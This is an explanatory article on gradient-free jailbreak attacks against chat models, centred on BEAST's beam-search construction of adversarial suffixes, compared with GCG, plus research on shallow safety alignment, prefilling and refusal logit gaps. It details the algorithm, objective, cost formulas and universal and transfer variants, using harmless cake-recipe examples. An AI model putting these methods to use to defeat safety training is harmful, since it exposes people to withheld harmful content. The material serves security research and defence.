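# Beam search and other gradient-free token-probability attacks on language models, and the grey-box access model

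## What does a reader need to know about tokens, probabilities and jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to produce text its developers trained it to withhold. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Researchers now also find them by automatic search, usually for a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to a request the model would otherwise refuse. Some of these searches use gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internal weights. Gradient-free token-probability attacks instead guide the search with the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The best known of these attacks, BEAST (2024), builds its string with beam search, a method for finding likely sequences. An attacker who can see those probabilities but not the weights has grey-box access,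 which lies between white-box access (the weights as well) and black-box access (only the text the model returns).

### How a model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the context "So long and thanks for", after which "all" and "the" are likely tokens and "of" and "wasn't" are unlikely. Most English tokens are whole words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens in the textbook's example.

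Inside the model the probabilities start out as logits, which are unbounded scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts them. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

P(token *i*) = exp(logit *i*) / Σ exp(logit *j*), summing over every token *j* in the vocabulary

In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-token vocabulary, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

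The software that runs the model still has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same context yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "your" would come up about 15 times in 100. Chat systems mostly sample, and they divide every logit by a constant called the temperature before the softmax. In the four-token example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 100 leaves all four tokens at about 0.25. The software then adds the chosen token to the context, the model computes a new distribution, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a special end token.

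### The probability of a whole string

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. An example is the continuation "all the fish" after "So long and thanks for". The first two probabilities below come from the textbook, and the third is made up to complete the example.

| Token | Probability, given all that precedes it | Logprob |
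|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | −0.821 |
| the | 0.77 | −0.261 |
| fish | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| whole string | 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.50 = 0.169 | −1.775 |

A logprob is the natural logarithm of a probability. It is zero when a token is certain and more negative the less likely the token is. Programs and commercial interfaces usually work with logprobs because logarithms turn products of many small numbers, which are awkward to handle, into sums.

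Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long strings tend to look less likely than short ones. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the exponential of the average negative logprob. Here the average is 1.775 / 3 = 0.592, and exp(0.592) is about 1.8, so the model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between 1.8 equally likely tokens. If "gravel" replaces "fish" and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, the string's probability falls to about 0.0003 and its perplexity rises to 14.3. A string built by a search that ignores readability can contain many such unlikely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities from two models are hard to compare if the models split text into tokens differently.

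This arithmetic also works on strings the model didn't write. During training, the model receives the correct text up to each position, regardless of what it would have predicted, and the training program records the probability it gave to the true next token. Forced scoring uses the same operation to measure how probable the model finds a continuation that someone supplies, token by token. For example, one can classify a film review by checking whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability after the words "The sentiment of this review is:". An attacker can use the same method to check how likely a model is to begin an answer with particular words.

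### The chat template

Before a chat model processes a user's message, code called the chat template arranges the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, using special tokens to mark where each turn starts and ends and who is speaking. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which the developer instructs the model to talk like a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The sequence begins with the system text, which contains the developer's instruction. The user's question comes next, followed by a mark that closes the user's turn. The sequence ends with a mark that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates its answer from there.

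The next-token distribution matters for the attacks at two positions in this sequence. At the end of the user's text, before the closing mark, it gives the probabilities of tokens that could continue the user's message. After the mark that opens the assistant's turn, it gives the probabilities for the first token of the answer. The user of a chat service normally controls only the text inside the user's turn, so anything an attacker adds there has to affect the answer even though these marks separate the two.

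The template tokens that normally follow the user's text can affect whether a chat model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that removing them lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-Chat-7B, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3-Instruct-8B. At the last token of the instruction, the models' internal states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while at the template tokens after it they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

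Templates vary between model families, which complicates comparisons. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists different turn markers for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and Gemma 2's template has no place for a system prompt. In the experiments, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 received a system prompt asking for safe and honest answers, while Gemma 2 received none.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and suffixes

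Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that, given "What is the capital of France?", it might carry on with "What is the capital of Germany?" Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses. In the third stage, preference training, people mark which of two responses is better, and the model is trained to produce responses more like the better one. Safety training is the part of this work that deals with harmful requests. In the textbook's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred response calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, while the other starts listing steps.

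A few such examples have a large effect because the model generalises from them to requests that were not in the examples. But Kolter (2023) argued in a talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that the training does not meaningfully erase the harmful knowledge and only covers it up. On that view, the model could still write the forbidden answer, but with a low probability.

A refusal is a response that declines the request, and refusals tend to open the same way. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen2.5 refused 91 of a set of harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". Refusals can also be predicted before the response begins. A linear classifier that read the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt predicted which prompts would be refused, with a score of at least 0.992 on all seven models (1 is perfect,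 0.5 is guessing). But whether a model refuses still depends on which tokens are sampled. At a temperature of 2, 43% of sampled responses to refused prompts diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began like any known refusal.

The uniform wording of refusals lets researchers quickly check whether an attack has worked. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists 29 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", and counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of them. The list also includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a full answer with a warning that the act is illegal would count as a refusal. Aimless rambling would count as a success if it contained none of the phrases.

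*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) divides jailbreaks into two broad kinds. Prompt-level attacks rely on the meaning of readable text written by a person or another model. Token-level attacks search directly over tokens, and the results need not make sense to a human reader. These attacks usually produce an adversarial suffix, a sequence of tokens that follows the unchanged request in the user's turn and alters how the model answers it.

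A search needs a target it can score, and "a harmful answer" is too vague. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead targets the opening of a compliant answer. Suppose a developer had trained a model to refuse all requests for cake recipes. The target string would be "Sure, here is a recipe for a cake", and the search would look for a suffix that makes those words probable at the start of the assistant's turn. The target repeats the request because, if it were only "Sure", a suffix could succeed by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

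### Beam search as a decoding method

Greedy decoding can miss a high-probability sequence because it commits to one token at a time. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial sequences, and the number it keeps is called the beam width. At each step, it extends each partial sequence by every possible next token, scores the results by total probability, and keeps only the best few.

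This example runs a search of width 2 for two steps, starting from "The train leaves", with made-up probabilities. In the first step, the model gives "at" 0.40, "from" 0.35 and "every" 0.25. The search keeps "at" and "from" and drops "every". In the second step, it extends the two sequences it kept.

| First token | Second token | Probability of the pair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| at (0.40) | noon (0.50) | 0.20 | kept |
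| at (0.40) | six (0.30) | 0.12 | dropped |
| at (0.40) | dawn (0.20) | 0.08 | dropped |
| from (0.35) | here (0.60) | 0.21 | kept, best found |
| from (0.35) | platform (0.40) | 0.14 | dropped |
| every (0.25) | hour (0.96) | 0.24 | never scored |
| every (0.25) | day (0.04) | 0.01 | never scored |

Greedy decoding would have produced "at noon", with probability 0.20. Beam search does slightly better with "from here", at 0.21. The most probable pair is "every hour", but beam search missed it because "every" had too low a probability at the first step to be kept. A width of 3 would have found it here, but with more computation. No fixed width smaller than the vocabulary is guaranteed to find the most probable pair in every case.

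*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) measured how often greedy decoding and beam search miss a translation model's highest-scoring output. It compared them with an exact search, too slow for everyday use, on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. Greedy decoding missed the highest-scoring translation for 73.6% of the sentences. Beam search missed it for 57.7% at width 10 and for 53.6% at width 100, which was ten times slower. The misses were useful, because the model's highest-scoring translation was empty for about half of the sentences. Beam search can therefore find good sequences with little computation, though it often misses the best one. A good sequence may be enough for an attacker, who only needs a suffix that works.

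### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Exhaustive search is infeasible for suffixes too, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token strings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou and colleagues, is the gradient-based attack that researchers usually compare others against. It starts from a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens and uses forced scoring to compute a loss, the negative logprob of the target string given the request and the suffix. One backward pass through the model then gives a gradient for every vocabulary token at every suffix position, which roughly estimates how much each single-token replacement would lower the loss. These estimates are unreliable because gradients describe small changes and replacing a token is a large one, so GCG uses them only to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position.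 It then picks 512 single-token replacements at random from the shortlist, runs the model forward on each to get the true loss, and keeps the best. The original experiments repeated this cycle 500 times, for a total of 256,000 forward evaluations per suffix.

The choice of which position to change has a large effect on success. Unlike GCG, the earlier method AutoPrompt first picks one position at each step, then tests replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 3% and 57%. These models date from 2023, but researchers still use GCG as a baseline. Najmuldeen and Mousavi ran a shorter, 150-step version of GCG on 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks. Its attack success rate (the share of requests for which a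 judge counts the attack as successful) was 44% on one benchmark and 54% on the other for Llama-2-7B, and 28% on both for Llama-3-8B.

GCG has two steps that require different access to the model. It first uses gradients to shortlist candidates, which requires the weights. It then chooses from the shortlist using only the probability of the target string. BEAST chooses in a similar way but draws its candidates from the model's next-token distribution instead of using gradients.

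## How does beam search build an adversarial suffix?

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, short for Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack. BEAST starts with an empty suffix and adds one token at a time to the end, as a model does when it generates text, while keeping several partial suffixes in a beam. GCG instead starts from a full-length suffix and swaps tokens inside it.

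Some earlier attacks used beam search to edit an existing text. *BeamAttack* (2023) replaces the words of a text one at a time and keeps the K versions that change the model's output the most. With K = 1, this is greedy search. BEAST leaves the request unchanged and adds new text after it.

### The algorithm

The prompt has four parts in a fixed order: the system text, the user's request, the suffix, and the template's closing marks, which end the user's turn and open the assistant's. The search has three settings. The beam width k1 is the number of partial suffixes it keeps, k2 is the number of new tokens it tries after each, and L is the suffix's maximum length in tokens.

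1. The search gives the model the system text and the request, without the closing marks, and reads the next-token distribution. It samples k1 different tokens in proportion to their probabilities. These form the first beam of k1 suffixes, each one token long.
2. For every suffix in the beam, the search reads the distribution over the token that would follow it and samples k2 different tokens. Adding each of these to its suffix gives k1 × k2 candidates.
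3. The search adds the closing marks to every candidate and computes its score. The score is lower the more likely the model is to begin its answer with the target string.
4. The k1 candidates with the lowest scores become the new beam. The search also stores the best suffix it has seen at any length so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the suffixes are L tokens long. The search then returns the stored suffix.

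BEAST keeps all k1 opening tokens without scoring them and starts scoring with two-token suffixes. It returns the best-scoring suffix it has found, which may be shorter than L because an extra token can make the score worse. Every suffix in the beam has the same length, and BEAST extends the stored best suffix again only if it is also in the current beam. BeamAttack instead pools the previous survivors with the new candidates, so an older version can stay in the beam and be modified further.

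In the chat template, step 2 takes its proposals from the end of the user's text, and step 3 takes its scores from the start of the assistant's turn.

### The objective

For a target string of *d* tokens, *t*1 to *td*, the score of a prompt *x* is the perplexity of the target given that prompt:

score(*x*) = exp( −(1/*d*) × Σ log P(*ti* | *x*, *t*1 … *ti−1*) ), summing over *i* from 1 to *d*

*x* includes the closing marks. The search computes the score in one forward pass, using forced scoring. The lowest possible score is 1, which would mean the model was certain to begin its response with the target.

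For any one request, *d* is fixed, so the candidate with the lowest perplexity also makes the target most probable. GCG's loss, the negative logprob of the target, would rank the candidates in the same order. Sadasivan and colleagues took their requests and target strings from AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Like GCG's loss, the objective covers only the opening words of the response, on the assumption that a model that starts to comply will usually continue.

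### A worked example

Suppose again that a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for cake recipes. The request is "Tell me how to bake a cake", and the target is two tokens, "Sure," and "here", to keep the arithmetic short. The perplexity of a two-token target is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two tokens' probabilities. The numbers below are made up. Without a suffix, the model gives "Sure," a probability of 0.01 and "here" a probability of 0.81 after "Sure,", so the perplexity is 1/√0.0081, or 11.1.

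The settings are k1 = k2 = 2 and L = 3. After the request, the model gives "for" a probability of 0.40 and "with" 0.25, and the search samples these two tokens. It then extends and scores the suffixes for two rounds.

| Suffix | Probability of the suffix | P("Sure,") | P("here") after "Sure," | Perplexity of the target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| for my | 0.120 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 10.0 | dropped |
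| for a | 0.080 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 5.0 | kept |
| with no | 0.038 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 8.3 | dropped |
| with fresh | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.3 | kept, best so far |
| for a friend | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 6.7 | dropped |
| for a party | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.5 | kept, returned |
| with fresh fruit | 0.011 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 4.0 | kept |
| with fresh lemon | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 5.0 | dropped |

The search returns "for a party". With that suffix, the model would begin its answer with "Sure, here" 16% of the time, up from 0.8% without it.

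After the first round, "with fresh" had the best score, but both of its extensions scored worse. A search that kept only the leader would have dropped "for a" and missed the eventual winner. If the search had not drawn "party", the best score in the second round would have been 4.0. The search would then have returned "with fresh", which is one token shorter, because it stores the best suffix found so far and "with fresh" scored 3.3.

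### Proposing tokens and selecting them

Given the same four candidates in the first round, an ordinary beam search of width 2 would have kept the two most probable, "for my" and "for a". BEAST dropped "for my" and kept "with fresh", the least probable of the four. Ordinary beam search uses the model's probabilities both to propose tokens and to choose which sequences survive. BEAST uses them only to sample tokens, then chooses among the resulting candidates based only on the target.

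This separation is also why BEAST scores only a sample of the possible extensions. Ordinary beam search can compare every extension, because one pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Those probabilities don't show how a new token in the user's message would change the answer, so BEAST has to run the model again for each extension it scores. With a beam of 15 suffixes and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 480,000 possible extensions at each step, and with k2 = 15 BEAST scores 225 of them.

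If the objective is the perplexity of the prompt itself, the two roles merge again. Sadasivan and colleagues used this objective in a different kind of attack, which tries to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. The search looks for the continuation that makes the whole prompt least surprising to the model, and they point out that BEAST is then the same as beam-search decoding. (Their printed formula has a minus sign that would reverse the aim described in their text.)

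The proposals don't have to come from the model under attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) mainly attacked classifiers, which are language models retrained to output a label such as "spam" or "not spam". These classifiers have no next-token distribution to sample from, so the proposals came from a small, separate language model and the candidates were scored on the classifier. For the Pythia family of models, the proposer had 14 million parameters, while the largest target had about 12 billion. With k1 = k2 = 7 and 25 tokens, this takes 169 proposal passes through the small model and 1,176 scoring passes through the target. The search still found suffixes that changed the label.

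*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) changes only BEAST's proposals in another way. Its version of the search accepts only sampled tokens that pass a filter built from counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion tokens of text. The filter rejects a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens contains pairs that are too rare, with the threshold set so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. BEAST's average success rate on ten open models was 0.10 both with and without the filter, though a rate that low could not have fallen much.

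That result fits the reason Sadasivan and colleagues give for sampling from the model. Tokens with a high probability under the model as the next word of a user's message tend to read naturally there, so the suffixes are more readable than GCG's, which are mostly gibberish. But the objective doesn't reward readability, and the search picks whichever of these tokens make the target output more likely. The published examples begin as recognisable phrases and often drift into misspellings, stray symbols or another language.

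Howe and colleagues measured the perplexity of 21 texts before and after a BEAST attack. Average perplexity rose in 9 texts, and the highest perplexity in any ten-token window rose in only 2. The texts were already very uneven, which makes a short suffix hard to notice. The proposals came from the small model rather than the target.

### What the search costs

The cost follows from the steps. The first beam takes one forward pass. Each of the remaining L − 1 steps takes k1 passes to get the proposals and k1 × k2 passes to score the candidates. The total is

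passes = 1 + (L − 1) × (k1 + k1 × k2)

Sadasivan and colleagues used k1 = k2 = 15 and L = 40 as the defaults for jailbreaks. Each step then takes 15 + 225 = 240 passes, so the 39 steps take 9,360, and the first pass brings the total to 9,361. With k1 = k2 = 3, each step takes 12 passes and the total is 469. The table gives the totals for the five beam sizes they compared, where k is the shared value of k1 and k2.

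| k | Proposal passes | Scoring passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 351 | 469 |
| 5 | 196 | 975 | 1,171 |
| 7 | 274 | 1,911 | 2,185 |
| 9 | 352 | 3,159 | 3,511 |
| 15 | 586 | 8,775 | 9,361 |

Scoring takes most of the computation and grows with the square of k. GCG's original setting needed 256,000 forward evaluations, about 27 times as many as BEAST at k = 15, for a suffix half as long. It also needed 500 backward passes to compute gradients.

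The search can take fewer than 9,361 forward passes, because one pass can both score a candidate and supply the distribution for its next token, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) note in *ADAPT*. A language model computes a next-token distribution at every position of its input, and the distribution at the end of the suffix does not depend on the closing marks or the target that come after it. The pass that scores a candidate therefore also gives the proposals for extending it. Only the first beam, which the search never scores, needs separate proposal passes. With k = 15, one pass produces the first beam, 15 extend it, and 8,775 score candidates, for a total of 8,791.

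Running time is not exactly proportional to the number of passes, because a graphics processor (GPU) handles many candidates in one batch. All the candidates for a request also begin with the same text, so a program that starts from scratch for each candidate spends much of its time recomputing the request. *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, average 78 tokens, while suffixes usually have about 20.

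The usual remedy is a cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the shared text. But the standard version copies these results for every candidate, and with BEAST it ran out of memory on all five models that Wang and colleagues tested. They instead kept a single copy and expanded it briefly when the model needed it. This cut BEAST's running time on Llama-3-8B from 24 minutes to 14 without changing the search.

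Researchers measure the computation and time an attack uses in several ways. The toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records each attack's forward passes, elapsed time and number of arithmetic operations, and it measures finding a prompt separately from sampling answers to it. The one-minute limit in the title of the BEAST paper refers to one particular GPU. When Boreiko and colleagues compared BEAST with other attacks, they dropped that limit because it made the comparison unequal, and counted arithmetic operations instead.

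### What k1, k2 and L trade off

A larger k1 keeps more partial suffixes at each step, so a candidate that is behind has more chance to overtake the leader later, as "for a" did in the example. A larger k2 gives the search more tokens to choose from after each suffix, but it also brings in less likely ones. In the earlier four-token vocabulary, "all" and "the" were the most likely tokens and "that" the least likely. With k2 = 2, the search mostly draws "all" and "the". With k2 = 4, it draws all four tokens every time, because it samples without replacement, so it can pick "that" at any step where "that" scores best on the objective. A larger k2 therefore makes suffixes less readable, even though the model still proposes every token.

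Sadasivan and colleagues set k1 equal to k2 for simplicity, so their results don't separate the effects of the two. As k rose on Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded more often, but the suffixes became harder to read and the search slowed down. The quickest runs took 10 seconds per request, and those with k = 15 took 2.65 minutes. When they added a defence that blocked prompts with unusually high perplexity, k = 7 worked best. Above that, the losses from blocked prompts outweighed the gain from a wider search.

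Computation grows roughly in proportion to the length L, since each extra token adds one more step of similar size. More steps cannot worsen the final score, because the search stores the best suffix it has found. They may not improve it either, though, and each added token lengthens every later pass. With a fixed time budget, a wider search also leaves time for fewer tokens. Sadasivan and colleagues reduced k from 15 to 9 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna when the limit was one minute, because the larger model was slower and the search could not add enough tokens in time at k = 15.

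### The limits of adding tokens at the end

BEAST never changes a token after adding it to a suffix. If the unscored first step draws a poor opening token, every suffix built from it keeps that token, whereas GCG can replace the token at any position at any time. The selection step also doesn't enforce diversity, so all k1 surviving suffixes may share the same first two tokens, and the search then explores only continuations of those two tokens.

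Cardoso and colleagues ran into both problems when they used beam search for a harmless purpose, finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B to learn what the feature responds to. They only had to change the objective, from the perplexity of a target to the strength of the feature at the last token. They give the hypothetical example of a feature that responds only to the word "foo". A search that can only append would keep adding "foo", when improving the words before it might work better.

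Their own method also inserts tokens in the middle of the text and runs several separate beams, so that one family of candidates cannot crowd out the rest. The repetition problem comes partly from their objective, which measures the last token of the text. BEAST measures the answer that comes after the closing marks, which encourages repetition less, but it also cannot revise its earlier choices.

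A second limit comes from the way text is split into tokens. BEAST builds a sequence of tokens, but the user of a chat service types text, which the service may split into different tokens. For example, if the search adds "flower" directly after "sun", the typed text is "sunflower", which the service may turn into a single token that the search never tested. The search's score would then apply to a token sequence that the user can't produce by typing.

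Many programs check for this problem only within the suffix. *AdversariaLLM* splits the whole conversation into tokens at once, which also catches merges where the suffix meets the request or the closing marks. In 3,000 runs of GCG, which has the same problem, this stricter check rejected 2% more candidates than existing checks, and 94% of the runs had at least one of these extra rejections.

### Variants

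In one variant, the objective selects only one token in every *n*, and the model's ordinary sampling fills in the others. The suffix then has *n* × L tokens, so with L = 40 and *n* = 5 it would have 200 tokens, 40 of them chosen by the objective. This should make the suffix more readable because more of the text comes from ordinary sampling, but Sadasivan and colleagues reported no measure of readability for these runs. They found no trend in the success rate as *n* went from 1 to 5, while the time per request rose from 2.58 to 5.57 minutes.

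Another variant looks for a single suffix that works on many requests. At each step, the search runs the model on every request followed by the same partial suffix, adds up the logits for each possible next token, and applies softmax to the sums. Each token's resulting probability is proportional to the product of its probabilities after the individual requests, so a token needs a reasonable probability after every request to have much chance of being selected.

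For example, suppose that "please", "with" and "and" have probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 after one request, and 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 after another. Multiplying each token's two probabilities gives 0.05, 0.16 and 0.05, which become 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19 when scaled to add up to 1. "With" is now the most likely token, although it was not the most likely after either request.

The search samples k2 tokens from this combined distribution and scores each candidate by the sum of its losses over all the requests. If the loss is the perplexity, as it is for a single request, the requests with the highest perplexity contribute most to the sum, so the search favours suffixes that improve those requests. For example, if two requests have perplexities of 2 and 20, halving the 20 lowers the sum by 10, while halving the 2 lowers it by only 1.

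When an attacker builds one suffix for several requests, the number of candidates stays the same, but each candidate needs a pass for every request. At the default settings, ten requests take 93,610 passes, as many as ten separate runs. The resulting suffix may also work on requests outside the search. Sadasivan and colleagues built two suffixes from ten AdvBench requests each and tried them on eighty others. A beam of 15 did better than a beam of 10, both on the requests used in the search and on the new ones.

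Perplexities can also be added across models to prepare a transfer attack. One such attack added the target text's perplexity on Vicuna-7B to its perplexity on Vicuna-13B, so that the search favored suffixes that worked on both. The resulting suffixes were then tested on models not used in the search.

The attack does not need a target string. In another experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues instead maximised the perplexity of the model's own output, with k = 9 and L = 40, to make a chatbot answer ordinary factual questions badly. People who compared the answers judged more of them incorrect with the suffix than without it.

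## Why can making the opening words likely undo a refusal?

GCG and BEAST both score a suffix by how likely it makes a short compliant opening, although the attacker wants the whole answer. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) explains why attacks use this substitute. Many different texts would count as a harmful answer, so testing a suffix directly would mean generating an answer, at one forward pass per token, and running a classifier on it. Computing the probability of a fixed short opening takes one pass. The substitute works only if a model that begins a harmful answer tends to continue it, as the chat models in that study did.

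### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced this tendency to how safety training changes a model. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on the 330 harmful instructions of the HEx-PHI benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. The chat version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Pretrained Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and pretrained Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers began the pretrained models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Because the pretrained models already tended to continue a refusal once it was begun, safety training only needed to teach them to begin one.

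Qi and colleagues next measured where training had changed the models. They collected a harmful answer to each instruction and compared the two versions' next-token distributions at every position in it, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

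Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 and changes nothing else. The whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely. But if the first token appears anyway, the rest is as likely as it was before training.

Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers. With the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 10, 20 and 40 tokens in 51.5%, 56.1% and 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first five tokens. An adversarial suffix is meant to reach the same starting point indirectly, by making the model produce the opening itself.

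The researchers then trained the chat model further on 256 harmful instructions. In half of the training cases, the response started with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. After this training, prefilling succeeded in at most 4.5% of cases, though this test closely resembles the training. GCG is a harder test because the training didn't include its suffixes. Its success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. Shallow training therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of GCG's success against this model.

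Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training stays shallow. First, people who write example responses don't start to help and then refuse halfway through. Second, preference training scores responses that the model produces, and once these all open with a refusal, it rarely penalizes the later part of a harmful answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a third reason, which is that training mostly changes the start of a refusal because the later tokens are already likely. They measured the probability that pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. It rose sharply after the first few positions and settled at around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose. A token's training loss is its negative logprob, so a first refusal token with a probability of 0.01 would add 4.6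 to the loss, and a later one with a probability of 0.5 would add only 0.7. Their formal proof assumes that the later probabilities are close to 1, so the measurements support only a weaker version of the result.

This explanation also predicts failures far from the start of an answer. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful phrase at a random point in a refusal, the models often continued from the phrase, even after a long stretch of refusing. Protecting the opening words, or even the first hundred tokens, would not remove this weakness.

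### Tests on newer models

Other training methods can affect tokens beyond the opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference training suppressed each token of unsafe responses. Presenting the training examples in a staged order raised the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models, and prefilling became less effective. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies. The changes from this training are spread across the assessment and peak near the decision.

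Models also carry safety information that their answers don't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found an internal signal of harmfulness that grew as a harmful answer got longer. When the researchers interrupted the answer with the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, the signal was easy to read at those tokens but much weaker at the tokens the model had generated.

In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) prefilled the answers of three recent commercial models on 100 AdvBench requests. Without prefilling, each model complied with at most one request. With the same compliant opening for every request, compliance was 78% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 19% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With an opening that restated the request, as the AdvBench target strings do, the rates were 83%, 56% and 1%. Some recent models still tend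 to continue a compliant opening, but the Claude result shows that a developer can largely prevent this.

### The refusal-affirmation logit gap

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, a paper begun at the security company Palo Alto Networks, measure the first-token effect with a single number. They take the logits for the first token of the answer and compare two lists of tokens, one of typical refusal openings such as "Sorry" and one of affirmative openings such as "Certainly":

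gap = highest logit on the refusal list − highest logit on the affirmative list

If the leading refusal token's logit is *g* higher than the leading affirmative token's, the softmax makes the refusal token *e^g* times as probable. For example, if "Sorry" has a logit of 6 and "Sure" has 2, the gap is 4 and "Sorry" is about 55 times as probable. If the gap is zero, they are equally likely.

Li and Liu computed the gap for all 520 AdvBench requests before and after instruction and safety training, using the same chat template both times. For every model, the gap grew on at least 97.5% of the requests. The table gives the median gaps and the probability ratios they imply.

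| Model | Gap before | Ratio before | Gap after | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 2.2 | 12.7 | about 330,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 11 | 14.8 | about 2.7 million |

The gap depends on the lists and on how each model splits text into tokens, so the table doesn't rank the models by safety. The first token is a reasonable place to measure, because under greedy decoding it was on the refusal list for 92.1% to 98.8% of the requests. The method misses refusals that take several tokens to become recognisable.

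Suffixes that closed more of the gap also succeeded more often. Li and Liu's search selects suffixes that close the gap, so they also tested random suffixes and a plain "Sure" suffix, and found the same relation. They also removed from Qwen2.5-7B's internal states a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. This raised the success rate from 0% to 60% without any suffix, compared with 52% for one of their suffixes. That suffix shifted the internal states away from the direction 2.5 times as far as a random suffix did.

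A suffix can close the gap between two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure", by making "Sorry" less likely without making "Sure" more likely, so closing the gap doesn't always lower the target-string loss. That loss covers several tokens but only one wording.

### A low loss is not a successful attack

In the earlier cake example, the suffix "for a party" gave the opening "Sure, here" a probability of 16%. That 16% covers every answer that starts with those words, including answers that go on to say the model can't share recipes. If only a quarter of the answers with this opening contained a recipe, the model would open this way and give a recipe 4% of the time. The search would not count recipes that start with other words.

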